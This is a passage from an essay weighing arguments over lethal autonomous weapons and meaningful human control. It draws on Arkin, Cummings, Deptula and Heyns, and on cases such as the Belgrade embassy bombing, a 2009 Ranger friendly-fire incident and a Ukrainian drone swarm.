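Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, starts from how soldiers behave. In a 2006 report by the US Army's Surgeon General on the ethics of soldiers and marines serving in Iraq, about 10 per cent said they had mistreated noncombatants, which included needlessly damaging property as well as hitting or kicking people. Seventeen per cent agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Forty-five per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. Mistreatment was more common among those who were angry.

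Arkin, a roboticist, thinks machines could behave better than people under the same conditions, though not perfectly, and so kill fewer civilians. A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can wait when a target is uncertain. It feels no fear or desire for revenge. It could have better sensors than a soldier and combine information from more sources before firing. It need not distort new information to fit prior expectations, as the crew of the Vincennes probably did. It might also watch the soldiers beside it and report their crimes.

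The accident reports make the case for machines hard to dismiss, but Arkin compares real soldiers with machines that did not exist. He also lists problems that researchers had yet to solve, including how to tell combatants from noncombatants. *Crimes of Dispassion* argues that such arguments are often too abstract and idealistic, and that killing by machine can weaken the moral restraint of the people who order it.

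Some of the advantages have little to do with autonomy, because the operator of a remotely controlled robot is also out of danger and can wait before firing. A robot's obedience may also be a disadvantage. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, but a government that wants a massacre could rely on machines built to follow its orders.

Speed and jamming are more practical reasons to leave the decision to machines, as ship defence and the drone war in Ukraine show. A weapon that needs human permission may fire too late, or not at all if its link to the operator is jammed. Sparrow, who opposes weapons that fire without permission, points out that once one country has them, its rivals have a strong incentive to build their own.

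A country that required human approval for every shot could lose ships and battles to one that did not. Deptula, in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that experienced operators who know the law can use force more ethically with autonomous weapons, given responsible design and suitable controls. On this view, a ban would be counterproductive.

These are strong reasons against requiring approval at the moment of firing, but a person still needs to decide earlier what the weapon may attack. Many Ukrainian pilots choose their target before jamming cuts the link. The difficult cases are weapons that have to search for targets after the link is gone.

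### Certifying the weapon

In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), Cummings calls meaningful human control "illusory" and proposes meaningful human certification instead, which would keep people responsible without relying on a tired operator. Two American mistakes illustrate her reasoning.

In 1999 a US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists. The intended target was a warehouse about 500 yards away, but planners had supplied the wrong coordinates. Giving the pilot more control would probably not have helped, because people had made the important decision days or weeks earlier. In 1994 US fighters patrolling northern Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and killed all 26 people on board. That decision was urgent and the target was moving. One investigation found that 130 human errors contributed to the accident.

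Cummings therefore proposes two certifications. A senior decision-maker, with legal advice, would certify that the target is legitimate and specify under what conditions. Engineers would then have to prove that the weapon can identify and engage it better than a person could in similar circumstances. She thinks the Tomahawk missile already passes the second test for buildings and other well-mapped, fixed targets. In 2019 no weapon passed it for moving targets that appear without warning. If one ever does, she argues, armed forces will be obliged to use it. She also wants to end American manufacturers' protection from liability for accidents on the battlefield.

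This is the most practical of the proposals, because it gives designers and senior officers duties they have time to perform. It would also reduce the pressure to put all the blame on the operator. But one of its two certificates can fail even when the other doesn't. If the target record is wrong, a missile that passes every accuracy test will still destroy the wrong building, as happened at the embassy and apparently at the school in Minab.

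The engineering test is also very demanding. If people misidentify 1 per cent of targets and a new weapon only 0.5 per cent, a trial would need about 4,700 attempts by each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Someone would have to decide whether to compare the weapon with rested experts or exhausted conscripts. The trial would have to resemble the next war, including any new forms of enemy deception. Cummings acknowledges that engineers did not yet know how to test such systems for unforeseen conditions.

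### A mistaken shooting in Afghanistan

In August 2009, Ray Ramos was leading US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, 20 hours into a firefight. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), he recalls that radio intercepts showed the enemy tracking the patrol and closing in. His snipers reported enemy movement through high-powered scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his eyesight.

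This example strongly supports Arkin's argument, because the men were tired, in danger and had good reason to expect an enemy where they thought they saw one. Ramos agrees that AI might have changed the outcome by combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions, but he concludes that letting a machine decide would be a mistake. "AI computes; it does not judge", he writes, and in close combat someone has to judge whether a child crouching by a road is playing, hiding or planting a bomb.

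His conclusion may be right, but the shooting is weak evidence for it. Ramos had judgement, experience and skilled colleagues, but it seems nobody had warned him that Rangers were where his men were aiming. An autonomous weapon with only the same reports would probably have fired too. With a reliable map of every Ranger's position, both Ramos and the weapon would have held fire. The case supports giving people better information, and perhaps letting software block a shot at friendly troops. It doesn't show whether a person or a machine should make the final decision when both have the same facts.

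The account is better evidence for the responsibility argument. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision had been his, so nobody had to work out whether a programmer or a manufacturer should answer for it. Elish's warning still applies, because Ramos's willingness to take the blame could have discouraged others from asking why the platoon had no better way to check its positions.

Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or over the open ocean, where there is less clutter, but the shooting down of Iran Air 655 is a reason for caution even there.

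### Does the carrier-landing comparison apply?

Carrier landings became much more accurate when software took over part of the pilot's work, and hardly anyone thinks a navy should give up that improvement to preserve human control. The same reasoning applies to parts of an attack, such as steering a missile, which a machine should usually do if it does it better. Some questions about a target's identity also have definite answers. For example, investigators can establish whether an aircraft was friendly, so a navy could in principle compare a computer's identification errors with a crew's.

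Humans and machines cannot be compared on accuracy alone when a decision depends on values. Suppose software correctly predicts that a strike will kill an enemy commander and three civilians. Whether three deaths are excessive depends on how much the commander's death would help, and two honest officers may disagree about that. A programmer could set the limit at two civilians or at ten, but no number of trials would show which limit was correct, so whoever sets it makes the moral decision that the machine then applies.

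Heyns makes a similar distinction between machines that help line umpires in sport and judges who decide court cases. People accept a machine that reports where the ball landed, but a court also has to weigh what happened, and people expect a human to do that.

The people at risk are different too. A carrier pilot has chosen a dangerous job and benefits from safer landings. Civilians near a target have not agreed to the risk, so they can reasonably demand stronger proof that the new system is safer.

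### Approving each shot or deciding in advance

A final approval adds something only if the approver may know more than the person who made the earlier decision. The most common reason is that time has passed. If the chance that civilians enter an area is 2 per cent in each hour, then

chance that civilians have arrived = 1 − 0.98^hours

This comes to 2 per cent after one hour, 18 per cent after ten and 38 per cent after a full day. Permission that was reasonable when given may be reckless by the end of the day. A commander can have someone check again before each shot, or set the permission to expire after an hour. Expiry is cruder, but it works without a radio link.

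The five arguments therefore require different things at different times.

| Argument | What a person should decide beforehand | When a person should also approve the particular attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law of war | Which targets, where, for how long and at what civilian cost | The target's status is doubtful, or the situation may have changed |
| Responsibility | Who answers for the design, the orders and the use | The approver has the time and evidence to make a real choice |
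| Dignity | Whether the weapon may hunt people at all | Someone can see the target and could show mercy |
| Reliability | In which conditions the tests justify using it | Conditions differ from the tests, and the approver has separate information |
| Escalation | How much force the weapon may use in reply | The first shot could start or widen a war |

Only Asaro's reading of the law and the strictest version of the dignity argument come close to requiring a human decision about every attack. The other arguments allow people to make that decision in advance, provided the limits are tight enough. In a US Army War College monograph, Deveraux (2026) urges the Pentagon to define appropriate human judgement for the whole engagement process, instead of fixating on what an operator can do after switching the weapon on.

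Decisions made in advance can still be far too loose. Castellanos-Jankiewicz reports that a swarm of ten Ukrainian drones killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut in about 2024. The report is more specific than the earlier claims of killing without approval, but it also relies on a drone maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy. He said that AI identified the targets within a selected area: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". Somebody authorised an attack on that area without choosing the individual targets. To meet even the less strict reading of the law, that person needed good reason to believe that nobody there was a civilian, wounded or trying to surrender, and that this would still be true when the drones arrived.
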